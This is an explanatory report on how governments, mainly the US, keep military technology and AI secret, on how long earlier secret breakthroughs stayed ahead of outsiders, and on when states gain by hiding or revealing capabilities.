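# Government secrecy about military AI and who gains from it

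## How does a government make a technology secret?

A government uses laws, security clearances and physical barriers to limit who may know about its weapons, its intelligence methods and the research behind them. Most of the modern US secrecy system dates from the Second World War and the early Cold War, when the country was building nuclear weapons. The system now covers artificial intelligence too, with commercial AI models running on government computer networks that only cleared staff can use.

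Some observers conclude from this history that important innovation, including AI, moves into secrecy when its strategic value is high. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), a paper on US defence, gives a short version of this "secrecy argument", saying that other countries would try to keep secret any breakthrough that gave them a strategic advantage. The full argument has three parts.

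1. Governments pull the most valuable innovation into secrecy, so the public sees older or weaker technology.
2. Governments misstate what they have, hiding some abilities and exaggerating others.
3. The gains from secret technology go to different people than the gains from AI that companies sell on the market.

One of these claims can be true while another is false, so this report tests each separately. A government could hide a great deal without exaggerating anything, and a secret radar could protect a whole population even if one contractor took all the profit. "Moving into secrecy" must be defined first. There are several possible definitions in US law, because the government has several tools for keeping technology secret and they cover different things.

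### Classification and special access

Governments make a technology secret mainly by classifying information about it. Under an executive order that President Obama signed in 2009, officials mark information confidential, secret or top secret, depending on whether its release would do damage, serious damage or exceptionally grave damage to national security. To read it, a person needs a clearance, which the government grants after a background investigation. The person also needs a "need to know", meaning that someone in charge of the information has decided that the person's job requires it, so a top secret clearance alone gives access to very little.

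The order lets officials classify only information that the government owns, produces, commissions or controls. If a company uses its own staff and money to find a better way to train a model, the method is not automatically classified, even if it would be useful to an army. Nuclear weapons are the exception. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about their design is secret from the moment anyone creates it, a rule that lawyers call "born secret". *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) treats the act as a ready precedent for controlling sensitive AI research, provided that the controls survive constitutional review. Congress has not extended the rule to AI.

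The US government restricts some secret and top secret material further. Intelligence agencies divide their most sensitive material into compartments, each with its own list of approved readers. The Pentagon has special access programmes, which are classified programmes with tighter limits on who may know of them than ordinary clearance imposes. It admits that some of these programmes exist but hides their details, and it does not acknowledge others at all. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) describes the tightest category, the "waived" programme, in a discussion of how Washington might reassure rivals about its AI. The secretary of defence can leave information about a waived programme out of the usual reports to Congress and share it only with the chair, the ranking member, the staff director and a designated security manager of each defence and intelligence committee. The paper also suggests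 that novel weapons derived from powerful AI might end up in special access programmes, but this is a prediction and not a report of existing weapons.

In an October 2026 memo, Pentagon officials blamed outdated classification and declassification procedures for "dysfunction" that endangered the department's mission (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). If officials classify clumsily, much of what they keep secret is not valuable, and the number of secrets is a poor guide to where the best technology is.

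### Secrecy orders on inventions

An inventor gets a patent by describing the invention well enough for a skilled reader to make it, which is a problem for a government that wants to keep the invention secret. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can issue a secrecy order on national security grounds that blocks the patent and forbids the inventor to disclose the invention. Congress had granted this power temporarily in both world wars. *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026) explains that Congress made it permanent in 1951 because the coming peace treaty with Japan would have automatically released the wartime inventions.

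A group at the Patent Office first screens new applications against a classified list of sensitive subjects. The most recent edition that outsiders can read dates from 1971 and includes solar generators and inflatable boats as well as chemical warfare agents. The 2009 edition was released almost entirely blacked out. When an application looks sensitive, the office shows it to the defence agencies. Under the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*, if the head of one of those agencies concludes that publication would harm national security, the commissioner of patents must issue a secrecy order. If the government has a property interest in the invention, it is enough that publication might do harm.

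What the order forbids depends on its type. The Patent Office's manual, the USPTO's *Secrecy Orders*, distinguishes three:

- Type I covers unclassified technology with a military or space use. The inventor can still exploit it widely, and can seek patents in listed allied countries, but must not export it unlawfully.
- Type II treats the application like any other classified document. It goes to firms that have a security agreement with the Pentagon.
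- Type III is the general order, under which the inventor may tell nobody without the commissioner's written consent, although a permit often loosens this.

All three cover the invention itself, in any form, as well as the paperwork. The rules also apply to conversations that took place before the order. An inventor who has already described the idea to an American in the United States must warn that person about the order. An inventor who has described it to a foreigner must not tell them about the order, and must report the conversation to the Patent Office.

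An order lasts one year, but the commissioner renews it whenever the sponsoring agency finds that the national interest still requires it, and the law sets no limit on renewals. Orders in force during a war or a declared national emergency last until some months after it ends. An inventor who discloses the invention can lose the patent, be fined up to $10,000 and be imprisoned for up to two years. An inventor who objects to an order must first petition the Patent Office, which passes the petition to the defence agency for a decision. If the petition is refused, the inventor has sixty days to appeal to the secretary of commerce. The USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) estimated that the office would receive about five petitions a year to lift an order.

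Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic went through nearly all of this process. They were married engineers at Detroit's water department who had an idea for confusing heat-seeking missiles by spraying liquid from the back of an aeroplane, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Congratulations, your genius patent is now a military secret*. Their *Complaint and Jury Demand* (2014) gives the dates. They applied for a patent on 28 July 2007 and planned to license the invention, possibly to the military. On 22 January 2009 the Patent Office issued a secrecy order at the Air Force's request. The office kept examining the application, and on 21 November 2011 it told the couple that their claims were now allowable but that it would withhold the patent.

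That notice let the Damnjanovics seek compensation, because an inventor can file a claim once a secrecy order is the only thing preventing a patent. The claim goes to the agency that asked for the secrecy, and they filed theirs in June and July 2012. FBI agents visited their house to make sure they understood how serious the matter was. A second secrecy order followed in November 2013, and the Air Force rejected the claim in full in March 2014.

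The couple sued that May. The government then lifted the order, saying that the technique would suit only a few aircraft and needed cumbersome equipment. The couple's lawyer attributed the decision to the lawsuit. In *Damnjanovic et al v. United States Department of the Air Force* (2015), Judge Linda Parker of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan dismissed the free-speech claim because the couple were no longer under any restriction. She also dismissed the claim that the government had taken their property unconstitutionally, because the 1951 act provides the only route to compensation. She let the claim under the act itself go forward, and the government settled it for $63,000 in December 2015. Lifting the order had prevented a ruling on the free-speech question, and Nestor wants the law changed so that inventors can still raise it after their orders are lifted.

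At the end of fiscal 2024, 6,471 invention secrecy orders were in force, according to Patent Office figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. The evidence for fiscal 2025 is thinner. *Your patent sucks* (Hansen, 2026), a video by a practising patent attorney, gives 6,543 orders in force and 18 new orders on private inventors. *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024), a web article evidently updated since its date, gives 102 new orders and 30 lifted. Adding the new orders to the 2024 total and subtracting those lifted also gives 6,543, so that figure is probably right.

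| Fiscal year | New orders | Of these, on private inventors | Orders lifted | In force at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 45 | 21 | 8 | 5,915 |
| 2021 | 61 | 29 | 0 | 5,976 |
| 2022 | 87 | 1 | 6 | 6,057 |
| 2023 | 125 | 25 | 27 | 6,155 |
| 2024 | 356 | 0 | 40 | 6,471 |
| 2025 | 102 | 18 | 30 | 6,543 |

Most secrecy orders cover work that the government was already paying for. Private inventors account for only 94 of the 776 new orders in these six years, about one in eight, and for none of the 356 in the record year. An order is also no indication of an invention's value, according to the Patent Office manual, so the total of 6,543 should not be read as a count of stolen breakthroughs. The published counts are not broken down by subject, so outsiders cannot tell how many orders concern AI, if any do.

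Secrecy orders also miss some AI work because they apply only to patent applications. AI companies increasingly keep their best training methods as trade secrets instead of patenting them, a trend that *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) attributes to commercial interests.

### Export controls

Under export controls, the government requires a licence before anyone sends listed goods, software or technical data abroad, and in many cases before anyone shares them with a foreigner inside the country. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes how the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, used this power in June 2026 to direct the AI company Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A directive like that limits who can use a product, but the product's existence and much about its abilities remain public. People often call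 both this and a special access programme "secrecy", although the two are very different.

### Four things that can be secret

A government can hide that a military AI system exists, how well it performs, how it works, or how the armed forces use it. It can hide any of these and disclose the others.

A government can keep secret a technology's existence, its performance, how it works or how it is used. Existence is the hardest to hide for long, but hiding it is the biggest obstacle to testing the secrecy argument, because outsiders cannot count programmes that nobody admits to. A government can also reveal a technology and keep its performance secret. An air force may fly an aircraft over a parade and still classify its radar signature, and a defence ministry may announce a targeting model and never publish its error rate. Secrecy about how a system works covers its design, its training data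 and the instructions that shape its behaviour. Secrecy about use covers which units have the system, which targets they use it on, and how much humans check it.

The Pentagon's dealings with AI companies show that the existence of a contract can be public while its terms are not. The public has known since mid-2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had Pentagon contracts. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reported that The Intercept, a news organisation, had to sue for the records. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) described one of the findings, a request to OpenAI for a tool with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that would seldom decline an instruction. Until then, the public had not known how the military wanted the system to behave. The contracts cannot show how the military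 then used it.

### Frontier models and classified networks

Much of the current argument is about frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable at a given time. In a paper on international security, OpenAI distinguishes them from narrow systems for image recognition or the late stages of targeting, but concedes that the boundary is blurring. When a company supplies a frontier model, it mainly hands over the weights, the billions of numbers set during training.

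A classified network is a government computer network cleared for secret or top-secret data. US defence networks of this kind are rated Impact Level 6 or 7. Some have no connection to the internet, so a model cannot be downloaded onto them. *The classified frontier* (2026) describes how an OpenAI representative arrived in May 2025 at Los Alamos National Laboratory, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, with armed security officers and locked metal briefcases. The briefcases held the weights of o3, then OpenAI's leading reasoning model, for a supercomputer on an isolated classified network.

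In that case the technology came from the market, and ordinary customers were using the same model. Only the questions the laboratory's scientists asked it and the data they gave it were secret. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) makes the point more generally in discussing hacking. It argues that governments able to classify the most capable general-purpose systems are unlikely to control them, and that the secrets will more probably be the tools, techniques and datasets used to apply such systems to military purposes. This is the most direct objection to the claim that valuable AI moves into secrecy, but a prediction from 2025 cannot settle the question. Military and commercial models have since begun to diverge. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the Pentagon was deploying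 commercial models adapted for defence users by further training or changed restrictions.

Leicht, in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, looked for signs of a separate frontier programme that the government has not admitted to. He found no major researchers working on one, no massive purchase of AI chips, and no broad contracts with private firms, though such contracts now exist. The missing researchers and chips are still fair evidence against a secret rival to the big laboratories, because training a frontier model from scratch takes a lot of both, but they are weak evidence against a small team adapting a commercial model in secret.

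### How China's law differs

China's Law on Guarding State Secrets also has three levels, with secrecy normally lasting up to thirty, twenty or ten years. But it covers more subjects, because its list of possible secrets includes science and technology and economic and social development as well as defence and diplomacy. The secrecy authorities decide whether something is secret when that is unclear. A 2024 revision also requires officials to protect "work secrets", matters that are not state secrets but would do harm if released.

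Inventors in both the United States and China need official permission before filing abroad for an invention made at home. When an invention is under a secrecy order, the US Patent Office withholds the patent until the order ends, whereas Chinese authorities can grant a defence patent and keep it secret. On paper, China's government can make civilian AI research secret without first owning or commissioning it. Outside the nuclear field, American officials mostly cannot do this by classification alone.

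## Did earlier military breakthroughs move into secrecy, and for how long?

Some earlier military breakthroughs did move into secrecy, and governments kept the files closed for decades. Outsiders usually reached the same result long before governments opened them. British codebreakers kept one discovery secret for nearly 28 years, but American academics published the same idea about six and a half years into that period.

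The lead time is the interval between a secret group reaching a result and outsiders reaching or learning it. It is shorter than the period for which the government keeps the work secret. The secrecy argument, that the public sees older technology than the state has, can be true only during the lead time. After that, the government is mostly hiding the history of its work.

The best-documented cases come from nuclear physics and codebreaking. Two from electronics, the transistor and the cavity magnetron, went differently.

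### Nuclear fission

Scientists in Germany, Denmark and Sweden discovered nuclear fission in December 1938 and published it openly, so every country started with this knowledge. In fission, a neutron, one of the particles inside atoms, hits a uranium nucleus and splits it, releasing energy and a few more neutrons. If on average more than one of these splits another nucleus, the chain reaction grows. Reactors keep this reaction under control, while bombs complete it in an instant. The later secrets were about how to make a chain reaction work.

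Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, was among the first to worry about keeping nuclear research secret. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, he had patented the idea of a chain reaction in Britain in the 1930s and persuaded the government to keep the patent secret. In January 1939, in New York, he asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission work quiet, but Fermi dismissed the request with "Nuts!"

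By mid-March 1939 Szilard and Fermi had found that fission releases neutrons, and German troops had marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. Fermi still thought science depended on publication, but he agreed to ask the *Physical Review* to hold the Columbia papers. On 31 March Szilard and his friends cabled a plan to Paris, where a rival team was doing the same experiments. Physicists would still send papers to journals, so that nobody lost credit for being first, but the journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile, laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Leading British physicists promised support.

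Frédéric Joliot, who led the Paris team, refused. According to Weart, he believed in open science, doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact whose only visible sponsors were two refugees, and needed credit for discoveries to raise money for nuclear power. Weart adds that Joliot had probably seen an American news release that wrongly suggested the main result was already public. The US government's 1945 history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* (Atomic Archive), attributes his refusal only to a letter that one American group had sent to a journal too early.

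On 22 April 1939 *Nature* printed the French estimate that each fission releases three to four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany wrote to their governments, and both countries began official research. Only two groups had been doing this experiment, and the plan to keep such results secret ended when one of them refused.

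Secrecy worked better in 1940, although the American government still would not impose it. In April an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves. Szilard held back his own paper on reactor design and persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to withhold one predicting that a reactor could turn ordinary uranium into a new element, later named plutonium, that would also undergo fission. Turner had not realised that he was describing the easiest route to a bomb. The United States used plutonium in the bomb it dropped on Nagasaki.

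The most important result that physicists withheld was about carbon. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing them, and Fermi and a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, found that carbon would work. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the measurement, but a senior colleague at Columbia, George Pegram, sided with Szilard, and the result stayed secret. Later that year German physicists measured carbon themselves, got the wrong answer and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never got enough of. Weart thinks that publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war, though nobody can prove it.

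In June 1940 two Berkeley physicists published the first step towards plutonium without realizing what it meant for bombs. Physicists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then wrote to journal editors, offering to have a committee review fission papers before publication. Within weeks the committee controlled what American journals published on fission, with no government participation. The army's Manhattan Project, which built the bomb, began only in 1942.

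Three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government disclosed a good deal about the atomic bomb project in the Smyth Report, a technical history. Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* describes how a group of young physicists in Pennsylvania, none of them expert in the subject, used that report and prewar papers to teach one another how reactors and bombs work. The Soviet Union had spies inside the project, and a Soviet physicist, Georgy Flerov, had also guessed that an American programme existed because journals had stopped publishing fission research. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test.

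### Colossus

From 1941 the German high command protected its most important radio messages with a cipher machine that the British called Tunny. The machine represented each letter as a pattern of five pulses and added a second letter generated by twelve rotating wheels. A receiver with the wheels in the same position added the same letter again to recover the original. To read a message, the British had to find the sender's wheel positions.

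Bill Tutte, a mathematician at the Bletchley Park codebreaking centre, found that one part of the encryption had no effect about 70 per cent of the time, because some of the wheels moved irregularly. The German text also had a pattern that held about 60 per cent of the time. When both were true, or neither was, the intercepted message agreed with the correct wheel position. This happened 54 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4), against 50 per cent for a wrong position. A difference that small shows up only in long messages, and finding it requires counting the agreements for every possible position.

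Tommy Flowers, a telephone engineer at the Post Office, built a machine called Colossus to do the counting. It used about 1,600 valves, the glass tubes that came before transistors. Most engineers then thought that so many would never run reliably together. Colossus read the message from paper tape at 5,000 characters a second and generated the wheel patterns electronically. It did its first job on 5 February 1944, according to Copeland's *Colossus*, and ten machines were running by the German surrender.

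Churchill then ordered the Colossus machines broken up, and the Official Secrets Act stopped the staff from talking about them. Two machines survived at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and the last one seems to have stopped in 1960. When the computer historian Brian Randell asked for information in the early 1970s, the prime minister, Edward Heath, refused. BBC's *The road to uncovering a wartime Colossus* quotes his reason, that the wartime operation "still has important current implications", but he did not say what they were. Copeland suggests that Britain may have sold captured Tunny machines to other countries and read their messages, but he gives no evidence that it did.

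The British government disclosed its work on Colossus slowly. In 1975 it released photographs and allowed Randell to interview the engineers. Williams (2018), in *The First Public Discussion of the Secret Colossus Project*, explains that Randell had to write about the machine as a computer and leave out codebreaking. By 1983 Flowers had clearance to describe the first machine's hardware but not its purpose. The United States declassified wartime papers on its function in 1996, and Britain released its own 500-page report on Tunny in June 2000. Much of the material is still classified, according to The Record.

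The secret lasted 56 years, but Colossus's lead in computing lasted less than two. The US Army's ENIAC, an electronic computer for calculating the paths of artillery shells, began working at the end of 1945, and the Americans announced it soon afterwards. *The COLOSSUS* (Randell, 1980) found no link between the two projects. Flowers visited ENIAC's builders in autumn 1945 but could not tell them that he had already built an electronic computer. No outsider had a comparable method for attacking Tunny, so the lead in that codebreaking lasted far longer.

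People who had worked at Bletchley also took some of the knowledge with them. Max Newman, who had run the section that used Colossus, founded a computing laboratory at Manchester, where in June 1948 a computer first ran a program stored in its own memory. Alan Turing designed another computer for the National Physical Laboratory. Sequential analysis, a statistical technique that Turing had invented at Bletchley, came into public use after the mathematician Abraham Wald independently rediscovered it.

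### Public-key cryptography

Two people who wanted to exchange coded messages traditionally needed the same secret key, and somebody had to deliver it. By the 1960s the British armed forces had huge numbers of keys to distribute. James Ellis, who worked at GCHQ's communications security branch, assumed like everyone else that a shared key was unavoidable. Then he read a wartime American report about a secure telephone. The listener would add noise to the line to drown out the speaker and then subtract it, which only the listener could do because only the listener knew what the noise was. Ellis realised that a message could be safe without a shared key if the recipient took part in encrypting it.

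In January 1970 James Ellis proved that people could, in principle, send secret messages without first sharing a secret key, but he could not find a practical method. Clifford Cocks found one in November 1973. The recipient picks two large prime numbers, P and Q, and sends out only their product, N. The sender raises the message, written as a number M, to the power N, divides the result by N and sends the remainder.

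Suppose P is 3 and Q is 5, so N is 15. The message 7 becomes 13, the remainder when 7 to the power 15 is divided by 15. The recipient, who knows the two primes, uses them to work out that the message must leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 and 2 when divided by 5. The only such number below 15 is 7. An eavesdropper who knew only N would first have to split it into its primes, which is easy for 15 but very hard for a number hundreds of digits long.

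Malcolm Williamson, a colleague, added a way for two people to agree on a key in public. They agree on a small number *x* and a large number to divide by, and each picks a secret number, *a* or *b*. One raises *x* to the power *a*, the other raises *x* to the power *b*, and each divides the result by the large number and sends only the remainder. Each then raises the number they receive to the power of their own secret number and again keeps the remainder. Both get the same result, the remainder of *x* to the power *ab*, which an eavesdropper cannot easily work out from the two numbers sent.

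*The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, by Ellis, compares these dates with those of the public discoveries. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman described the general idea at a conference in June 1976, and in November they published a key exchange almost identical to Williamson's. In April 1977 three researchers at MIT described RSA, which is nearly the same as Cocks's cipher. The secret work was therefore about six and a half years ahead on the idea and a little over three years ahead on the cipher. Williamson's lead is harder to date because he wrote up his simplest method only in August 1976, long after he had thought of it.

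The intelligence agencies noticed quickly. On 15 October 1976 Andrew Arenth of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American counterpart of GCHQ, wrote a memo concluding that the method was no longer secret. *Non-Secret Encryption*, Bomgardner's history for the NSA, also describes a classified paper Ellis wrote in July. Ellis thought that Diffie and Hellman had little idea how to make their scheme practical, but they worked out how within about a month.

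GCHQ said nothing in public about its work on public-key cryptography for another 21 years, until December 1997, a month after Ellis died. When Diffie asked Ellis in 1982 how he had invented the technique, Ellis replied that Diffie had. Ellis's account deliberately leaves out any uses of the method, so it is unclear whether Britain gained anything from its lead.

### Differential cryptanalysis

IBM had a longer lead than GCHQ, in a method of attacking ciphers. In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM for a system to protect messages from cash machines. The system IBM designed became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977. DES scrambles a message in sixteen rounds. Each round mixes the message with bits of the secret key and passes the result through small tables, called S-boxes, that turn six bits into four.

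In differential cryptanalysis, the attacker chooses two messages that differ in a known way and has both encrypted. The key changes both messages in the same way, so it cancels out of the difference between them. The attacker can therefore predict how the difference will probably change from round to round without knowing the key. With one input difference, for example, the first S-box produces the same output difference for 8 of the 32 possible pairs. If the final difference matches the prediction, the attacker can start to deduce the key.

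IBM's designers knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974. In *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994), Coppersmith, one of the designers, lists the rules they adopted in response. One rule was that no S-box could give the same output difference for more than 8 of the 32 input pairs that share a given difference. Others forced any chain of differences to pass through an average of at least about 1.6 S-boxes per round. The probabilities multiply, so with *n* S-boxes involved the attacker's chance is at most about (1/4) to the power *n*.

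The government published the cipher in full, but IBM did not disclose the reasons for its design. Coppersmith says this followed discussions with the NSA. Explaining the design would have revealed the attack, which works against many other ciphers, and the United States would have lost some of its advantage in cryptography. Many people concluded from the silence that DES had a hidden weakness.

Academics discovered the attack independently. In 1990 Sean Murphy published it in a paper on FEAL, a Japanese cipher, and Eli Biham and Adi Shamir soon applied it to DES. In *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, they broke an eight-round version in a few minutes on a personal computer. Their best attack on the full sixteen rounds needed about 160 trillion messages chosen by the attacker and encrypted by the target's machine. That supports Coppersmith's account, since a cipher designed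 without knowledge of the attack would probably have been easier to break.

The lead was therefore about sixteen years. Just before *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* was printed, Biham and Shamir added a remark saying that Coppersmith had now told them what IBM knew and that the silence had lasted eighteen years. During that time, banks had a cipher that resisted the attack, while designers elsewhere had no warning of it.

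### The transistor and the cavity magnetron

The transistor had obvious military uses, but it became public within about six months. In December 1947 John Bardeen and Walter Brattain of Bell Telephone Laboratories found that a piece of germanium with metal contacts could amplify an electrical signal, a job then done by valves, which were bulky, fragile and hot. Mervin Kelly, who ran the laboratories, immediately made the work confidential. Hoddeson (2002), in *The Break from Bell*, writes that Kelly copied the procedures of the Manhattan Project, including a code name. But his main purpose was to give the lawyers time to file patents.

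Bell also had to find out whether the armed forces would classify the transistor. Hoddeson says the company felt obliged to get a military release and was relieved when it came in June 1948. According to PBS's *Telling the Military* (1999), however, Bell showed the transistor to a group of officers on 23 June, told them the press would see it the following week, and did not ask for permission. Some officers wanted to keep it secret, but none acted in time. Bell announced the transistor on 30 June.

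Bell then taught its competitors how to make transistors. In April 1952 it held a nine-day course for 40 companies that had each paid $25,000 for a patent licence, according to Computer History Museum's *1952*. They included Texas Instruments and Sony, both small at the time. Jack Morton, a Bell manager, had argued that the company would profit from other people's improvements. According to History of Computer Communications' *The Transistor*, Bell may also have expected the government to force it to share anyway, because the Justice Department had brought an antitrust suit against its parent company in 1949.

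Keeping the transistor secret would not have given the Pentagon much of a lead. Two physicists in Paris, Heinrich Welker and Herbert Mataré, filed a patent on a similar device on 13 August 1948, less than eight months after Bell's discovery. They had the device even though they did not fully understand how it worked.

The cavity magnetron is only a partial counterexample, because Britain shared it early with a friendly government but not with the public. John Randall and Harry Boot built it at the University of Birmingham in February 1940. It produced microwaves powerful enough for a radar set that could fit in an aircraft. Because Britain needed American factories, a mission under Sir Henry Tizard took a magnetron to the United States that September. Germany learned about the device in early 1943, when a British bomber carrying one crashed near Rotterdam.

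### The cases side by side

| Advance and first group | Why they hid it | How outsiders reached or learned it | Lead time | Official disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon for reactors: Fermi and Anderson, 1940 | Fear of a German bomb | Smyth Report, August 1945 | Up to 5 years | 1945 |
| Atomic bomb: Manhattan Project, July 1945 | To delay rivals | Soviet test, August 1949 | 4 years | 1945, in outline |
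| Colossus as a computer: Flowers, February 1944 | To protect codebreaking | ENIAC, end of 1945 | Under 2 years | 1975 |
| Colossus as a codebreaker: Tutte and Flowers, February 1944 | To protect codebreaking | US release of wartime papers, 1996 | About 52 years | 1996 to 2000 |
| Public-key idea: Ellis, January 1970 | Routine secrecy in cryptography | Diffie and Hellman, June 1976 | About 6½ years | 1997 |
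| First practical public-key cipher: Cocks, November 1973 | Routine secrecy in cryptography | RSA, April 1977 | Over 3 years | 1997 |
| Differential cryptanalysis: IBM, by 1974 | To protect the US lead in cryptography | Murphy, then Biham and Shamir, 1990 | About 16 years | Early 1990s |
| Transistor: Bell Labs, December 1947 | Patents and military review | Bell's announcement, June 1948 | 6 months | 1948 |
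| Cavity magnetron: Randall and Boot, February 1940 | To keep better radar from Germany | Crashed bomber, early 1943 | 3 years over Germany, 7 months over the United States | After the war |

Codebreaking secrets lasted longest because their value depended on the enemy's ignorance. If Germany had learned that Britain was reading Tunny, it would have changed the cipher machine, and Colossus would have been worthless. Writers on military strategy call this a clandestine capability, one that loses much or all of its effect once the adversary knows how it works. By contrast, a transistor radio works just as well when the enemy has one too, and the atomic bomb still worked after everybody knew about it. Secrecy about the bomb helped by slowing rivals' efforts to build their own.

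Secrets also last longer when few people can do the work, though this has less effect on whether anyone tries to keep them. Flowers may have been the only person in Britain who knew that thousands of valves could run reliably together. Public-key cryptography, by contrast, needed no rare equipment, and the government's lead ended quickly once a few outside mathematicians became interested in the problem.

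Having the state as the only buyer seems to matter least. GCHQ and the Manhattan Project had no other customer, but IBM also kept work secret when it designed DES for banks, as did the fission physicists of 1940, who were not selling anything. The armed forces bought most of the early transistors, and the government still took 36 to 48 per cent of American semiconductor shipments in the late 1950s. The field stayed open anyway, because Bell wanted transistors for its telephones and many other companies wanted to sell them.

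These cases also fit badly with the idea that governments pull innovation into secrecy. Physicists censored themselves while an admiral watched without intervening. IBM kept its own secret after talking to the NSA, and Bell's managers avoided the officers who might have stopped them. In each case the discoverers had a large say in what happened to their discovery. This suggests that AI companies' own interests will strongly influence what becomes secret. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* predicts that governments will hide how they apply general-purpose models more than the models themselves, and the codebreaking cases fit that prediction.

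### The secrets nobody has released

All this evidence is limited to what somebody chose to release. Ellis explains that agencies normally release cryptographic secrets only after it is clear that keeping them will bring no further benefit. The sample therefore leaves out secrets that are still useful, which are the cases that would best support the secrecy argument.

The known lead times are probably too short, because we may hear mainly about secrets that outsiders rediscovered. IBM's designers and GCHQ both told their stories after academics had published the same results. The sixteen years for differential cryptanalysis is the longest scientific lead in a small sample, and there may be longer ones. The US Air Force also flew stealth aircraft for years before acknowledging them.

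Secrecy can keep a breakthrough from the public without keeping it from a rival. John Cairncross, a Soviet spy at Bletchley Park, sent decrypted Tunny messages to Moscow during the war. Stalin's officials knew decades before the British public that Britain could read the cipher.

Insiders can also overestimate how far ahead they are. Ellis misjudged Diffie and Hellman by a matter of weeks. In 1979 Robert Kibler, an NSA mathematician, worried that the agency would lose its technical advantage as others discovered ideas known, "as we suppose", only to the agency. He was right to be cautious, because outsiders were already producing ideas that the agencies had missed. Ellis admits that GCHQ had not anticipated a family of public-key ciphers that Ralph Merkle and Hellman published in 1978, although those ciphers later proved weak.

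Even official disclosures can mislead. When the British government released photographs of Colossus in 1975, the caption said that the machine went into operation in December 1943 and that Turing's earlier work had fully influenced its design. Flowers's diary, which came to light after his death, shows that the machine reached Bletchley Park only in January 1944. The report on Tunny that Britain released in 2000 says that Colossus was entirely Flowers's idea.

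Historians write about the secrets that turned out to matter, which makes secret work look more impressive than it usually is. Most of the thousands of inventions under US secrecy orders will never get a history. A fair test would list the most valuable inventions of the period, secret or not, and then count how many of them governments hid and for how long. None of these histories includes such a test. The list would include the atomic bomb and Colossus, but also penicillin, the transistor, the integrated circuit and GPS, a system the US armed forces built and then let everyone use.

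## When does a state gain by hiding a capability, and when by showing it?

A state usually gains by hiding a military ability that an adversary could easily counter after learning about it, and by showing one that would work anyway. A hidden weapon cannot deter an attack, but revealing it gives the enemy time to prepare. Political scientists have argued about this trade-off since the Cold War. They treat a technology's value as only part of the decision, so a state may have good reason to show a very valuable weapon or to hide a minor trick for years.

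### Why states cannot simply announce their strength

James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) examines why governments fight even though war is expensive and both sides should prefer to agree on the likely outcome instead. Suppose two governments are disputing something worth $100 and a war would cost each of them $20. If each has an even chance of winning, war is worth $30 to each, and any split that gives both more than $30 is better for both than war. But if each is certain it will win, each values war at $80, and no split of the $100 can satisfy both.

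The two governments could correct this mistake by comparing what they know about their forces. Fearon argues that they often fail to because each also wants a favourable settlement. A government may exaggerate its strength to win concessions or discourage a later challenge. It may also hide its strength if disclosure would help the enemy defend itself or would spoil a surprise attack. Rivals understand these motives, so in Fearon's model they ignore any statement a government can make without consequence, because a weak state would make the same one as a strong state. They believe a signal only when a weaker state would lose too much by sending it. Mobilising troops can be such a signal, but it also makes war more likely.

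Fearon's example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders, like most European observers, thought their forces would almost certainly win. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had far better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and its leaders knew how much a decade of reform and training had improved their own army. Russia made no real concessions over Korea or Manchuria because the tsar and his advisers did not think Japan would dare to attack. Japan could not correct them, because they would have dismissed a boast, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder. Fearon's reading is plausible, though he concedes that nobody had yet worked out the theory linking hidden strength to disagreements of this kind.

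A secret weapon can improve its owner's chances in a war but also make that war more likely. Mahnken (2020), in *Selective Disclosure*, a study for a Washington defence research institute, argues that a rival unaware of classified American weapons will misjudge the military balance and may become confident enough to use force.

### Can the state replace it, and can the enemy respond?

Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, ask when a government should reveal a clandestine capability, such as Britain's reading of Tunny. One of their examples is the alleged American effort to disable North Korean missiles before launch by hacking and electronic interference. If North Korea's engineers understood which flaws these techniques exploit, they could repair those flaws, and the United States would lose most or all of the capability.

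A government with a secret military AI capability can say nothing, but then the capability deters nobody. It can claim to have the capability without proving it, but, as Fearon argued, the adversary then has good reason to suspect a bluff. Or it can demonstrate the capability, which is convincing but may show the adversary which weaknesses to fix.

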